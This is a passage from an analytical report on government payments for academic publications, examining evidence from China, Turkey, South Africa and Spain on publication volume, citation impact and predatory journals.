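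The penalties were also milder than some reports suggested. Nature Index reported that institutions that kept paying would have special-project funding suspended. But the science ministry's text allowed officials to summon or publicly criticise the institution and order it to change its rules. Until it did, it could not use national programme money for its publication costs. Bonuses paid out of national programme money had to be returned.

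The education ministry required universities in the Double First-Class programme to revise their rules and report back by 31 July 2020. Other universities were to follow the order according to their own circumstances. This gave the most freedom to many of the less prestigious universities, which had been paying the largest bonuses.

### How far universities complied

Some changes came quickly. *The End of Publish or Perish?*, from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, reports that in 2020 applicants to the National Natural Science Foundation could list only five representative papers, without citation scores. That July, the foundation and the science ministry banned using national grants to encourage paper production. Some universities had stopped paying for SCI papers before the order.

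Shu and colleagues found that 16 of China's 31 provincial science departments issued their own documents within a year, while the other 15 only forwarded the originals. None offered an alternative to SCI indicators. *A study on the content of integrity policies and research integrity management* reports that many academics took "not only papers" to mean that papers no longer counted. Some universities were so unsure how far to go that they suspended performance awards for the year.

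Shu and colleagues say that other universities replaced the cash with points for each paper and converted the points into salary at the end of the year. They consider this legal because the ministries prohibited only direct payments. That is debatable, since the science ministry's ban on tying bonuses to paper counts makes no exception for indirect payments. It is also unclear how common the practice is, because they cite the 2017 survey by Quan and colleagues, which cannot show what universities did after 2020.

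Times Higher Education's *China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'* gives a reason officials might not have pressed harder. The education minister and other senior administrators had themselves won promotion partly on publication counts and international rankings.

At least a few universities still openly paid large bonuses after the order. *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate* (Zou 2024) reports that two universities of traditional medicine, in Nanjing and Guizhou, each gave a team one million yuan (about $138,000) for a paper in *Nature*. That is close to the highest bonus in the 2017 survey, about 1.1 million yuan. The Nanjing university's paper was its first in *Nature* in 70 years, and the Guizhou paper was the first from anywhere in that province. Some academics defended the payments as fair reward for years of difficult work, and one education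 researcher explained that such a paper helps a university attract students and government funds. Two cases do not show that ordinary bonuses are still common. If mostly the prizes for exceptional papers remain, the incentive to write many quick papers has weakened considerably.

### Volume and choice of journal since the order

Many observers expected China to publish less. Futao Huang, a higher-education researcher quoted by Nature Index, thought there might be fewer low-quality or fraudulent papers and fewer indexed papers overall. The Max Planck Institute's paper predicted a considerable drop in submissions, especially of "filler" papers to lower-ranked journals.

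Shu and colleagues counted a record 590,649 Chinese papers in the Web of Science in 2020, the year of the order. *Analysis of Eastern Asia's Contributions to Major Orthopaedic Journals* found that papers from Asia in six leading orthopaedic journals also kept increasing that year, and concluded that researchers continue to publish without cash incentives. One year is too short to support that conclusion, because researchers had begun much of the work before the order and the pandemic led to many extra papers.

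*The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that China's publications in Scopus grew from about 604,000 in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. It calls this a 54% increase, but it divides the increase by the 2025 total. The correct figure is 117%, or about 12% a year. In the decade before the order, China's publications in SCI journals grew by about 14% a year, from 120,000 in 2009 to 450,000 in 2019 by Nature Index's figures. The slight slowdown may not be real, because the two indexes differ, and percentage growth tends to slow as a total becomes larger.

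China's research output kept growing after the 2020 order, so direct bonuses probably did not account for most of it. They may still have had some effect, because promotion rules, rising research budgets, disguised bonuses and the addition of journals to the indexes could have kept output growing without them.

Researchers could estimate the effect better by comparing universities. Shu (2023) published the data from the 168 policies in *Cash-per-publication policy in China's higher education institutions (1999—2016)*. If bonuses mattered, publication counts should have grown more slowly after 2020 at universities that had paid generously than at similar ones that had paid little, and the difference should be largest in the journals that had earned the highest bonuses. The study would also need to establish which universities actually stopped paying.

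There is less evidence on journal choice. The science ministry tried to influence it by allowing national grants to cover publication fees only for representative works and papers in the approved high-quality venues. Fees above 20,000 yuan also needed approval from the author's institution. This approval rule affected few ordinary papers. Shu and colleagues estimated that 89,165 Chinese open-access papers cost about $165 million in fees in 2018, an average of about $1,850 (around 12,000 yuan). The limit on which papers qualified could have affected more, since Shu's team calculated that between 58,769 and 83,961 of those papers would not have met it, equal to 14% to 20% of all open-access papers in the world. These figures are an upper limit on the possible decline, because authors could pay from other funds or choose different journals.

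Quick papers did not disappear after the 2020 order. Mendelian randomisation uses genetic differences between people to study the causes of disease. *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies* found exponential growth in papers using this method, driven mainly by authors in China. Such papers rose from 7.9% of Chinese submissions to the *European Journal of Epidemiology* in 2020 to 21.5% in 2024. But they also rose from 6.0% to 17.8% of British submissions, so Chinese incentives cannot be the whole explanation.

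### China's citation impact now

When the order came, *China's SCI-indexed publications* (Liu, 2020) described the country's citation impact as rising but still behind other major countries'. It has risen further since. In *The Securitization of Science*, the field-normalised citation score for papers whose authors were all in China rose from 0.849 in 2018 to about 1.01, passing the world average around 2024 or 2025. Papers with foreign coauthors scored between 1.72 and 1.86 from 2018 to 2022.

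The average score for all Chinese papers probably rose too, even though the share with no foreign coauthor grew from 77% in 2018 to 82% in 2025. If papers with a foreign coauthor scored about 1.8 in both years, the overall average rose from 1.07 to 1.15 while the number of papers more than doubled. The most recent scores are provisional because the papers are so new. China also publishes so much that its papers now strongly influence the world average, and many of their citations come from other Chinese papers.

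China is also strong among the most cited papers, where displacement should do the most damage. *The rapid growth in Mendelian randomization studies* reports that by 2024 China led the world in its share of the highest-quality research. *Improving disruptive research in the EU* (2026) found that China appeared to dominate the most cited papers on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, from 2015 to 2022. It advises caution about China's lead over the United States because the periods for counting citations were not ideal. If bonuses drew many of China's best researchers into quick, minor papers, the effect was too small to stop the country from reaching the top. The growth in funding could still have hidden a smaller loss.

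## Turkey: paid papers compared with unpaid ones

Turkey's research council, TÜBİTAK, has paid authors for papers in internationally indexed journals since 1993 and, unlike China, still does so openly. In an evaluation the council requested, *TÜBİTAK Türkiye Adresli Uluslararası Bilimsel Yayınları Teşvik (UBYT) Programının Değerlendirilmesi*, Tonta (2017) concluded that the payments had a negligible effect on the number of papers. This contradicts the common claim that payment raises volume, which is less disputed than the claim that it does not raise impact. Tonta and Akbulut then found that papers whose authors collected the money received about as many citations as papers whose authors did not.

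Both conclusions are weaker than they look, because the test of volume was too imprecise to rule out a large effect, and comparing paid with unpaid papers cannot show what researchers would have written without the scheme.

### What the scheme paid for

Between 1997 and 2015 TÜBİTAK paid 124 million lira in 2015 prices (about US$45 million) for about 157,000 publications. It paid an average of 826 lira per article, which the authors shared, and the average payment to an author was 448 lira. Tonta's figures for a later incentive imply that academics earned roughly 2,500 to 5,300 lira a month, so a typical payment was worth a few days' pay, far less than the larger Chinese bonuses.

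Payments depended on the journal. In 1998 an article in the top quarter of journals earned only 1.6 times as much as one in the bottom quarter. If a careful paper takes two and a half times as long as a quick one, as in the earlier example, quick papers brought in more money per hour. By 2007 the top rate was three times the lowest.

In 2013 TÜBİTAK changed the scheme's official aim from rewarding publication to raising impact and visibility, and gave each journal a score from 0 to 100. From 2014 it based the score on the journal's article influence score, a measure that gives more weight to citations from influential journals. The amounts for 2015 closely match

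payment = 500 + 7,000 × (s/100)^2.5 lira,

where s is the journal's score. The maximum was 7,500 lira, about US$2,700, but a journal with a score of 50 earned only about 1,740. Because even a score of zero earned 500 lira, a careful paper needed a journal with a score of about 41 to pay as well per hour as a quick one.

From 2006 to 2012, TÜBİTAK also put every indexed arts and humanities journal in the top class, because these journals had no impact factors. Authors received an average of 3,161 lira per paper for 234 papers in one Turkish journal of cultural history, compared with an average of 470 lira for papers in other journals published in Turkey. Of the 412 papers from that journal in the Web of Science, 389 had no citations when Tonta checked. The index covers the humanities poorly, so other scholars probably used these papers more than the citation counts show, but the top rate clearly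 did not depend on evidence of influence.

The 500-lira minimum caused a different problem in anthropology. In 2015, 82% of the money for the field went to 127 papers in *The Anthropologist*, an Indian journal that Tonta and Akbulut call predatory. The journal's score was 2.12, so each paper would have earned less than one lira without the minimum. The journal had published almost no Turkish papers before 2013, but in 2015, 320 of its 421 papers were Turkish. Some of these, including one on the bone density of skiers, had little to do with anthropology.

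The bonus was probably not the main incentive, because 193 of the 320 papers received no payment. TÜBİTAK paid nothing if an author's share was below 250 lira, so a 500-lira paper with three or more authors earned nothing. Promotion rules are a more likely explanation for those papers. The 127 paid papers cost 59,500 lira, about half a percent of what the scheme spent that year.

### Testing the effect on volume

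The number of Turkish articles in the Web of Science grew from 1,519 in 1993 to 28,662 in 2015. In *Does Monetary Support Increase the Number of Scientific Papers?*, Tonta (2018) used an interrupted time series of about 390,000 publications from between 1976 and 2015 to estimate how much of this growth the scheme caused.

In its simplest form, the model behind this method is

Y = a + bt + D(c + dk) + error,

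where t counts the years from the start of the series, D is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, and k counts the years since the policy began to have an effect. The trend before the policy is b, the immediate jump is c, and d is the change in the trend. If the policy made no difference, c and d should both be close to zero.

One year's output usually resembles the previous year's, so a model that treats the years as independent can mistake a chance drift for an effect. Hamaker and Mulder (2026), in *Interrupted time series model*, describe the usual solution, which is to model both the intervention and how each value depends on earlier ones. Tonta's version, ARIMA(1,1,0), models the change from year to year instead of the yearly total, and lets each change depend partly on the one before.

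Tonta estimated that the scheme added 564 articles in 1994, 651 in 1997, 826 in 2003 and 1,175 in 2015. None of the estimates was statistically significant, so Tonta called the effect negligible. But the 1994 estimate has a standard error of 390, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −200 to +1,330. Turkey published only 1,754 articles that year, so the result is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

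The estimates also seem to measure extra growth in yearly output, not extra articles. In Tonta's model, b is 14 before the scheme and about 43 afterwards. Both values are far below the average yearly rise in the number of articles, which was 71 between 1976 and 1992 and 1,234 between 1993 and 2015. They are closer to the slopes of straight lines through the yearly increases, which are about 12 up to 1992 and about 42 from 1994. If the estimates do measure growth, output grew by 564 articles more than expected in 1994, and by a larger amount in each later year. These amounts add up to about 19,000 articles a year by 2015, two thirds of Turkey's output.

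The payments almost certainly had a smaller effect than this. When a series grows by a percentage each year, any continued growth looks like a break from a straight-line trend, so percentages give a clearer picture.

| Period | Articles per year, start to end | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | 343 to 506 | 7% |
| 1986–1992 | 506 to 1,351 | 18% |
| 1992–1998 | 1,351 to 4,460 | 22% |
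| 1998–2004 | 4,460 to 13,199 | 20% |
| 2004–2010 | 13,199 to 22,833 | 10% |
| 2010–2015 | 22,833 to 28,662 | 5% |

*Calculated from Tonta's counts of Turkish articles in the Web of Science.*

Turkey's output began growing quickly before the payment scheme existed, and growth sped up only a little after the scheme began. If output had kept growing at its 1986–1992 rate, Turkey would have published about 3,600 articles in 1998 instead of 4,460. We cannot credit the payments with all of the extra 850 or so articles, because the Higher Education Council made indexed publications a criterion for promotion at about the same time.

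Tonta also used letters, notes and other short items as a comparison group, because TÜBİTAK paid less for them and eventually almost nothing. From 2005 to 2015 the number of these items grew by 162%, while articles grew by 102%, which fits Tonta's conclusion. From 1993 to 2005, however, articles grew by 834% and the other items by 497%. The payments may therefore have had some early effect, though promotion rules that favoured articles could also explain the faster growth in articles during that period.

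Later growth is also hard to credit to the scheme. The Web of Science began adding regional journals in 2006, and the number of Turkish journals it covered rose from a few to nearly 80. Over the next decade these journals published 38,700 articles, about a sixth of Turkey's total. The share of Turkish articles that TÜBİTAK paid for fell from 72% in 2004 to 28% in 2015. The maximum payment rose almost sixfold between 2012 and 2015, but output did not grow any faster, although three years is a short time for new research to appear.

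*Research funding in Turkiye* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about TÜBİTAK's funding as a whole. It concludes that a 2005 reform increased research output, with the momentum fading after 2015. That is hard to reconcile with the counts above, in which percentage growth halved after 2004. Because the result covers all of TÜBİTAK's funding, it also cannot show what effect the bonuses had.

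### Citations to paid and unpaid papers

To study impact, Tonta and Akbulut drew a random sample of 4,521 Turkish articles published between 2006 and 2015 and counted their citations up to February 2018. TÜBİTAK had paid for 1,679 of the articles.

| Measure | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| Median citations | 7 | 4 |
| No citations | 9% | 16% |
| Average journal impact factor | 1.6 | 1.5 |
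| Average article influence score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In Q1 journals | 25% | 19% |
| In Q2 journals | 22% | 19% |
| In Q3 journals | 22% | 24% |
| In Q4 journals | 28% | 33% |
| In journals without a quartile | 3% | 5% |

*From Tonta and Akbulut.*

Paid papers did somewhat better on citations and quartiles. But Tonta and Akbulut treat the gap in average citations as no real difference, because its p-value was 0.02 and they had set a threshold of 0.01. It would be significant at the more usual threshold of 0.05.

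Tonta and Akbulut also used a hurdle model, which estimates separately whether a paper receives any citations and, if so, how many. The odds of receiving at least one citation were 1.77 times as high for paid papers as for unpaid ones. Among cited papers, the paid ones had 18.5% more citations. Both results passed even the strict threshold, though they considered the second too small to matter.

Much of the citation gap may reflect the papers' age. TÜBİTAK paid for a shrinking share of papers, so the paid ones were about a year older on average, and the models did not adjust for this. Papers in the sample averaged 12 citations over about six years, or two a year, so one extra year could account for roughly two of the paid papers' three extra citations.

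Errors in matching the records bias the comparison in the opposite direction. TÜBİTAK had paid for almost 45% of all Turkish articles from these years, but Tonta and Akbulut could identify payments for only 37% of their sample. So roughly one in eight of the "unpaid" papers had probably earned a payment, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

### Why the comparison cannot measure the scheme's effect

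A larger problem is that most authors in both groups could have applied for the money. Suppose Turkish papers would have averaged 8 citations without the scheme, but the prospect of payment led everyone to write better papers that averaged 12. If half the authors later forgot to apply, paid and unpaid papers would both average 12, and the comparison would show no effect. It would also show no effect if the scheme had lowered the average from 16 to 12.

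Payment also came after publication, so only the prospect of it could have improved a paper, and authors who never applied had the same prospect. Tonta and Akbulut reason that if the scheme were effective, paid papers would collect more citations over time, but this holds only if the authors who responded to the incentive were also the ones who applied.

The two groups differ mainly because of who applied and who qualified. Authors had more reason to apply when the journal carried a larger payment, which would make paid papers look better even if the scheme changed nothing. From 2008 TÜBİTAK also limited payments for science papers in low-ranked journals. But the 250-lira rule excluded many papers with long author lists. Some of these were probably international collaborations, which, according to figures Tonta cites, were the only group of Turkish papers with above-average citation impact.

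Tonta and Akbulut acknowledge that they could not link payments to individual researchers, partly for privacy reasons, so they do not know whether the money encouraged anyone to aim for better journals. Their broader conclusion that payments graded by journal quartile do not seem to work is therefore too strong.

The evidence that researchers noticed the money is better. Yuret (2017), in *Do researchers pay attention to publication subsidies?*, used the 250-lira rule as a natural experiment. If a journal's rate is 1,000 lira, four authors receive 250 each, but five authors receive nothing. Yuret found evidence that Turkish researchers kept the number of coauthors low enough to be paid. This shows that the payments affected some decisions, but not that they changed how much research people did or how good it was, since some authors may only have left a colleague's name off the paper.

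Other rule changes could support similar tests. In 2013, for example, most archaeology journals that had earned the top rate dropped to the minimum. If the payments affected where researchers sent their papers, archaeologists' submissions to those journals should have fallen relative to submissions in fields whose rates stayed the same or rose.

Turkey's payment scheme expanded to include the social sciences and humanities in 2006. A study could test whether payment raises the number of papers by following the same researchers in these fields for several years before and after that date and comparing them with scientists, who were already eligible. It would need to count only papers in journals that the Web of Science covered throughout the period, because the index began adding more regional journals in the same year.

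### The 2016 incentive and the scheme today

In 2016 the government added a separate academic incentive open to all university teaching staff. It awarded points for publications, citations, projects and other activities, and anyone with at least 30 points received a monthly supplement the following year. Tonta put the supplement at about 250 to 800 lira, or 10% to 15% of salary, far more than most authors earned from TÜBİTAK. One article in an indexed journal was worth 40 points and a book 100, although no single type of activity could contribute more than 30. Tonta thought almost anyone who published once or twice a year would qualify, and that the system would be easy to manipulate.

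Tonta and Akbulut cite research in which some authors named this incentive as a reason for publishing in predatory journals. Turkish papers in such journals and at dubious conferences had increased significantly since the incentive began. It may have contributed to the increase, but promotion rules also gave authors a reason to publish there. The Higher Education Council later stopped counting papers in predatory journals towards promotion, although in 2020 it was still unclear how universities would identify those journals. The incentive was still in place that year.

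TÜBİTAK's own scheme continues in 2026, although Tonta had recommended a full review that would consider closing it. It now covers papers in 11,315 journals and pays 2,700 lira for a paper in a journal with an article influence score of 0.1, 41,000 lira for a score of 1.5 and 55,000 lira for a score of 3. Inflation has probably cancelled out the increase in payments since 2015, but they are much more steeply graded than in the 1990s. An author can apply for payment for at most ten papers a year, and at most five of those can be in journals with a score below 1.

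## South Africa: a flat subsidy per paper and predatory journals

South Africa pays universities the same amount for an article in any journal on an approved list, so its scheme is the one most similar to Australia's old formula. The payment is larger than Australia's was, at roughly R128,000 (about US$7,500) for a paper from a single university. Universities' output has more than tripled since 2005. Some of the extra papers went to predatory journals, which charge authors and publish with little or no real peer review. Later accounts overstate the evidence that the subsidy lowered citation impact. They rely on two studies, neither of which could test for that effect.

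### What a paper earns and who gets the money

The Department of Higher Education and Training introduced the policy in 2003 and revised it in 2015. The revised policy does not let payments differ between journals (DHET, 2015). Each article counts as one unit, which universities divide according to where the authors work. Foreign authors' shares earn nothing. Universities also earn one unit for each master's graduate and three for each doctoral graduate, according to DUT (2024), a guide for staff at Durban University of Technology.

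DHET's *Minister Blade Nzimande calls on young black academics to participate* reports payments of R5.227 billion for 40,847 units in 2022/23, an average of about R128,000 each. The 2004/05 total was R1.125 billion for 12,051 units, or about R93,000 each. These totals include graduates and creative work, so the rate for an article alone may differ a little. DUT puts it at around R100,000. Consumer prices in South Africa more than doubled over that period, so the payment per unit lost much of its real value, yet the number of units more than tripled. Output in Norway also kept growing as the value of a point fell.

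Universities decide what to do with the money, so a quick paper can be worth a large sum to a researcher at one university and nothing at another. At the University of Pretoria's health faculty, some departments pool it, some transfer it to research accounts for the people who earned it, and others split it. Under Stellenbosch University's *Guidelines Specific to Publication Incentive Funding* (2026), each faculty sets its own incentive per unit and should promote quality over quantity. The Conversation's *Incentives for academics can have unintended negative consequences* reports that some academics receive part of the subsidy in cash. According to *South African Journal of Science Volume 114 Issue 11/12*, a senior department official objected to this in 2017, saying that the subsidy is for universities and cannot ethically become take-home pay.

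### The growth in output

Publications rose from 7,230 units in 2005 to 21,019 in 2019, or 7.9% a year, according to DHET's *Report on the Evaluation of the 2019 Universities Research Output* (2024). The University of Johannesburg reported 3,513 units for 2024, or 13.52% of the national total, in *UJ extends four-year reign as South Africa's top research producer* (2026). This implies about 26,000 units nationally, so growth slowed to around 4% a year after 2019.

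Longer author lists cannot explain the increase, because coauthors share each unit. *A bibliometric analysis of South Africa's scientific outputs* (2011) suggests that collaboration with foreign authors best explains the rise in the country's papers. That may be true of an index that counts every joint paper in full, but a South African university receives fewer units for a paper with foreign coauthors. A wider choice of journals probably explains some of the later growth. From 2005 to 2014 the approved lists were the Web of Science, a social science index called the IBSS and the department's own list of local journals. Stellenbosch University's current list also includes Scopus and, for claims made since 2022, the Directory of Open Access Journals.

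It is harder to tell how much of the growth the subsidy caused. Universities had received money for publications long before the 2003 policy, so only the formula changed in 2004. Bizcommunity's *PhD incentive funding disappoints* reports that publications grew by 6.2% a year in the five years from 2005, while the number of doctoral graduates grew by 3.6%. Researchers at Nelson Mandela Metropolitan University concluded that the incentive worked better for papers than for doctorates. But a doctorate takes years and needs a supervisor, so papers might have grown faster than doctorates even without the subsidy.

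*Health research publications by South African authors from 1996 to 2015* found a sharp rise in output after 2003, which is consistent with the new formula having an effect. Output grew by an average of 3.3% a year in 1996–2000 and 13.6% a year in 2011–2015. The study also linked output to private spending on health. A better test would compare South African universities with research institutes that do not receive the subsidy, as Butler did in Australia.

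### The supposed fall in citations

Tonta and Akbulut cite Pillay for the claim that South Africa's publications almost doubled between 2004 and 2010 while citations per paper steadily fell. But Pillay (2013), in *Subject and discipline-specific publication trends in South African medical research, 1996–2011*, studied only medicine, where output almost quadrupled between 1996 and 2010. The national total of publication units grew more slowly, at 7.9% a year, a rate that would double it in nine years.

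Pillay found that citations per document fell throughout the period, but described no adjustment for the papers' age. A 1996 paper had about 15 years to collect citations and a 2010 paper had one or two, so the average would have fallen even if the newer papers were just as influential. The decline also began in 1996, well before the new formula.

South African medical papers were cited fairly well in the same data. They averaged 11.9 citations over the whole period, compared with 15.4 for Australia, 7.4 for Brazil and 4.9 for India. These averages don't show whether South Africa was improving or declining. Researchers would need field-normalised scores for each year to judge that, preferably for every field and not only medicine.

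The second study, *Does the DHET research output subsidy model penalise high-citation publication?* (Harley, Huysamen and colleagues, 2016), covers a single faculty. It examined 812 articles that health researchers at the University of Cape Town published in 2011, comparing the subsidy units the university received for each article with the citations the article had collected by December 2015. The correlation was −0.247 for plain citations and −0.192 for citations adjusted for field and year. Squaring these figures shows that the units explain only about 6% of the variation in the first measure and under 4% in the second.

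Tonta and Akbulut describe this as a negative correlation between output and impact, but the study did not measure anyone's output. An article's units reflect only the university's share of its authors, so the correlation shows that papers with more outside authors received more citations. This is a common finding in research on collaboration and would probably appear in a country with no subsidy.

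Harley and colleagues correctly attribute their result to collaboration, and argue that the formula penalises highly cited work by discouraging joint papers. Their concern is reasonable, but a university loses by sharing a unit only when it does more than its share of the work. If it supplies a fifth of the authors and a fifth of the effort, it earns as much for its time as it would from a paper of its own. The formula had not stopped these researchers from collaborating, since 72.5% of the articles had outside coauthors. On average, the articles received twice as many citations as similar papers worldwide. However, the faculty did not pass the subsidy directly to researchers, so they had less reason to respond to it than colleagues elsewhere.

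### Papers in predatory journals

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Mouton and Valentine (2017), in *The extent of South African authored articles in predatory journals*. They searched 116,373 papers that universities had submitted for subsidy between 2005 and 2014, looking for journals on the lists of suspect titles and publishers that Jeffrey Beall, an American librarian, maintained until 2017. They found 4,245 South African papers in 57 of these journals.

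Because critics had disputed some of Beall's judgements, Mouton and Valentine checked each journal themselves. They looked for false information about editors, invented impact factors and implausibly fast growth. The *Journal of Social Sciences*, for example, listed a board member who had died in 2003. The *African Journal of Business Management* grew from 243 pages in 2007 to 13,579 in 2011. They set aside ten journals as legitimate or impossible to judge, which left 3,906 papers, or 3.4% of the total. The evidence that the journals were predatory was strong for 2,891 of these papers and weak for the other 1,015.

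Most of the papers were recent. Seven of the journals with strong evidence against them had each published at least 100 South African papers since 2010. Together they published 111 in 2010, 304 in 2011 and 572 in 2014. Tonta and Akbulut cite the study for a 140-fold rise between 2004 and 2010, but that figure does not appear in the study, and its data begin in 2005. A rise that large is possible only from a tiny base, such as an increase from one paper to 140.

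These papers account for only a small part of the growth in national output, which rose 7.9% a year between 2005 and 2014, or by about 7,100 units in total. The 572 papers in the seven journals would make up 8% of that rise even if each had earned a full unit. These journals published just over half of the suspect papers in the study, so the share for all suspect papers could be nearer 15%.

| University | Suspect papers | Share of its papers | Share with strong evidence |
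|---|---|---|---|
| Mangosuthu University of Technology | 35 | 25.9% | 16.3% |
| Fort Hare | 380 | 25.4% | 14.7% |
| Walter Sisulu | 119 | 25.1% | 16.0% |
| Venda | 238 | 21.7% | 14.9% |
| Durban University of Technology | 137 | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| University of South Africa | 590 | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| KwaZulu-Natal | 436 | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Pretoria | 182 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Witwatersrand | 95 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
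| Cape Town | 44 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

*Selected universities, 2005–2014. From Mouton and Valentine.*

All of these universities earned the same subsidy per unit, so the payment alone cannot explain why a quarter of Fort Hare's papers were suspect but almost none of Cape Town's. One reason is that most of the papers with strong evidence against them were in the social sciences, humanities, economics and management, while the leading research universities have large science and medical faculties. In *Do not feed the predators*, De Jager, De Kock and Van der Spuy (2017) found 728 papers by South African authors in five suspect business and economics journals between 2013 and mid-2016.

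The approved lists were another reason, because all 47 suspect journals were on one of them, mostly the IBSS, which did not use citation data to choose journals. Authors and universities were therefore following the rules when they claimed the money, and Mouton and Valentine think many authors did not know what kind of journal they had chosen. They estimate the cost at R100 million to R300 million, depending on whether they count the weak or the strong cases. These are separate groups of papers, so together they cost at most about R390 million. The real cost was probably lower, because universities earned only part of a unit for many joint papers.

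### Rent-seeking and research capacity

In economics, rent-seeking means spending effort to obtain a transfer of money without creating anything of matching value. Muller (2017), in *Academics as rent seekers*, argues that publication subsidies, university rankings and grant competitions all encourage academics to do this. The public loses more than the subsidy, because researchers and administrators spend time winning it that they could have spent on useful work. Tonta and Akbulut quote Muller's argument that appeals to integrity are unlikely to succeed because the system rewards people who ignore them, and that only penalties with serious consequences for those people are likely to work.

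In the Mail & Guardian's *Publish or perish* (2012), Muller pointed out that a paper in a leading economics journal can take more than three years to appear, while one in a lowest-ranked journal may need only a few months, yet both earn the same subsidy. Muller added that a university can recruit productive researchers from its rivals, which raises its own count but not the country's, or give a position to a foreign academic whose papers would have appeared anyway. If that academic brings in two units a year, the university gains about R256,000 at the 2022/23 average, and the national count rises although nobody has done any more research.

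The argument explains why a flat payment encourages such behaviour, but it does not measure how much of the growth came from it. It also depends on what the papers are worth, because the public gets something for its money if the subsidy leads someone to complete a useful study. Muller also blames rankings and grants, so abolishing the subsidy would remove only one of the incentives.

The case for the subsidy is that it helped universities that did little research do more. DHET credits it with instilling a research culture and says independent analysts have linked it to the growth in output. The money can also pay for staff and equipment, which would raise output even if nobody responded to the incentive. In the early years, the department gave extra development funds to universities that fell short of their research targets.

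The University of Johannesburg is perhaps the best example. To build research capacity, it passed money on to the researchers who earned it, a choice the 2012 article defends. The university had 5,256 papers in Mouton and Valentine's database for the decade to 2014, and it earned 3,513 publication units in 2024 alone. The two counts include different things, but the growth is too large for that difference to explain most of it.

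Fort Hare has also improved on official measures. Ndlela's *Fort Hare tops EC universities in national research rankings* reports that its 2024 output per staff member, including research graduates, was 2.39, above the national average of 2.23. This is better evidence of activity than of quality, because the score is based on the same units that once rewarded its papers in predatory journals. Research Professional News' *Education scholars call for overhaul of South Africa's 'pay-for-papers' policies* covers a study by Evelyn Muthama and Sioux McKenna of historically disadvantaged universities, a group that includes Fort Hare. Muthama and McKenna object that the formula rewards the supply of publications whether or not anyone needs the knowledge.

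### Tightening the list

The government has mostly responded by changing which journals qualify. A ministerial review proposed larger changes in 2014: dividing units only among South African authors, and paying more for papers in journals with higher impact factors. Harley and colleagues point out that the 2015 policy adopted neither proposal.

The department later refused to pay for articles published in 2016 if the journal was on either of two lists, one of predatory journals and one of possibly predatory ones. Stellenbosch University reports that the department withdrew this decision after heavy criticism, especially of the second list, for which it had given no criteria. According to the University of Cape Town, the department also suspended its list of approved conferences.

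In April 2026 the department replaced the separate journal lists with a single list of more than 49,000 titles. DHET's *ZAPublication Monitor and the Journal Finder* (2026) acknowledges that universities had still been claiming for journals that the major indexes had removed over ethical concerns. CREST's *ZA Publications Monitor* (2026) explains that, under the new rules, articles earn no subsidy if an index has removed their journal or is re-examining it. The department no longer uses the IBSS as a source for the list. The rules apply to articles from 2026, which universities will claim for in 2027, so it is too early to judge the effect of the changes.

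Earlier experience suggests that removing journals one at a time has limited value. The Web of Science dropped the *African Journal of Business Management* in February 2012, and its South African papers fell from 214 that year to 26 in 2013 and none in 2014. But papers in the other six main journals rose from 335 to 572 over the same two years. One of them, another business journal, doubled its South African papers in one year. Some authors may have moved to another journal that was easy to publish in. The flat rate gives them no financial reason to avoid such journals.

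Removing a journal from the approved list can also hurt researchers who published in it in good faith. allAfrica's *When a Journal Falls Off the Education Department List* describes researchers whose work lost its standing because the department later dropped the journal, which was approved when they published in it.

The latest proposals go beyond the list. A ministerial notice is aimed at predatory journals, authors with implausibly large numbers of papers, and deals in which universities effectively rent a researcher's affiliation, which Muller had warned about in 2012. Some universities seemed alarmed, but McKenna welcomed the notice in *The varsity research subsidy game is up* (November 2026) and urged the department not to back down.

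## Spain and the comparisons across countries

Since 1989 Spain has paid a salary supplement to researchers whose publications pass a national evaluation. Researchers disagree about whether the supplement raised the country's output, because output also rose among people who could not receive it. Studies of many countries can partly solve this problem by using countries without payment as a comparison group. They find some evidence that volume rises after a government starts to reward research results, and little sign that average citation impact falls. But few of the systems in these studies pay by the number of papers, so the studies only indirectly test the claim that paying for publication counts raises volume but not impact.

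### The Spanish salary supplement

University professors and scientists at CSIC, Spain's national research council, can ask a commission to evaluate six years of their research. Applying is voluntary, and each pass permanently raises their salary. Applicants submit their main papers, books or patents from the period, and for years the commission relied heavily on journal rankings. A researcher who already has enough good papers to pass gains nothing from another one, so the supplement should raise volume mainly among people who would otherwise publish too little to pass. By 2005, 47% of tenured professors had passed for every period, and 28% had never passed, in some cases because they had not applied.

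Jimenez-Contreras, Anegon and Lopez-Cozar (2003), in *The evolution of research activity in Spain*, concluded that the scheme had raised Spain's output of indexed papers above its earlier trend. Policymakers also credited the scheme with the growth. Osuna, Cruz Castro and Sanz Menéndez (2010), in *Knocking down some Assumptions about the Effects of Evaluation Systems on Publications*, tested this claim with an interrupted time series and control groups. After 1989, papers by researchers eligible for the supplement increased considerably, but so did papers in the control groups. Osuna and colleagues attributed the growth to higher research spending, more researchers and the gradual maturing of Spanish science.

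Whether Spain's share of the world's indexed papers rose above trend after 1989 depends on how the trend is calculated. The share was 0.62% in 1979, 0.96% in 1984, 1.47% in 1989 and 2.09% in 1994. The 1994 figure is above the 1.98% Spain would have reached by gaining as many percentage points as in the previous five years, but below the 2.25% it would have reached by growing at the same percentage rate. Much of the move to international publishing also came before the supplement could have had much effect. The proportion of Spain's indexed papers written in Spanish fell from 42% in 1980 to 18% in 1990.

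These results don't rule out an effect of the supplement. Researchers in the control groups may have written papers with eligible colleagues, which would have raised output in both groups even if only the eligible researchers responded to the money. The response also seems to have varied by field. *Principles and criteria used by the National Evaluation Committee of Research Activity* (2010) reports that until 2004, researchers' publishing habits matched the commission's criteria in the hard sciences but not in economics or the social sciences, even though the same salary incentive had been in place for 15 years. Success rates in economics had recovered sharply by 2007, but the commission had relaxed its reliance on ranked journals in 2005, so the recovery may not reflect a change in how economists published.

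In 2021 Delgado-López-Cózar, who had worked on the 2003 article, joined a call for Spain to abandon this kind of evaluation because it relied too heavily on citation-based indicators. The call is consistent with the earlier finding, since a scheme can raise output and still do harm.

### Submissions to *Science*

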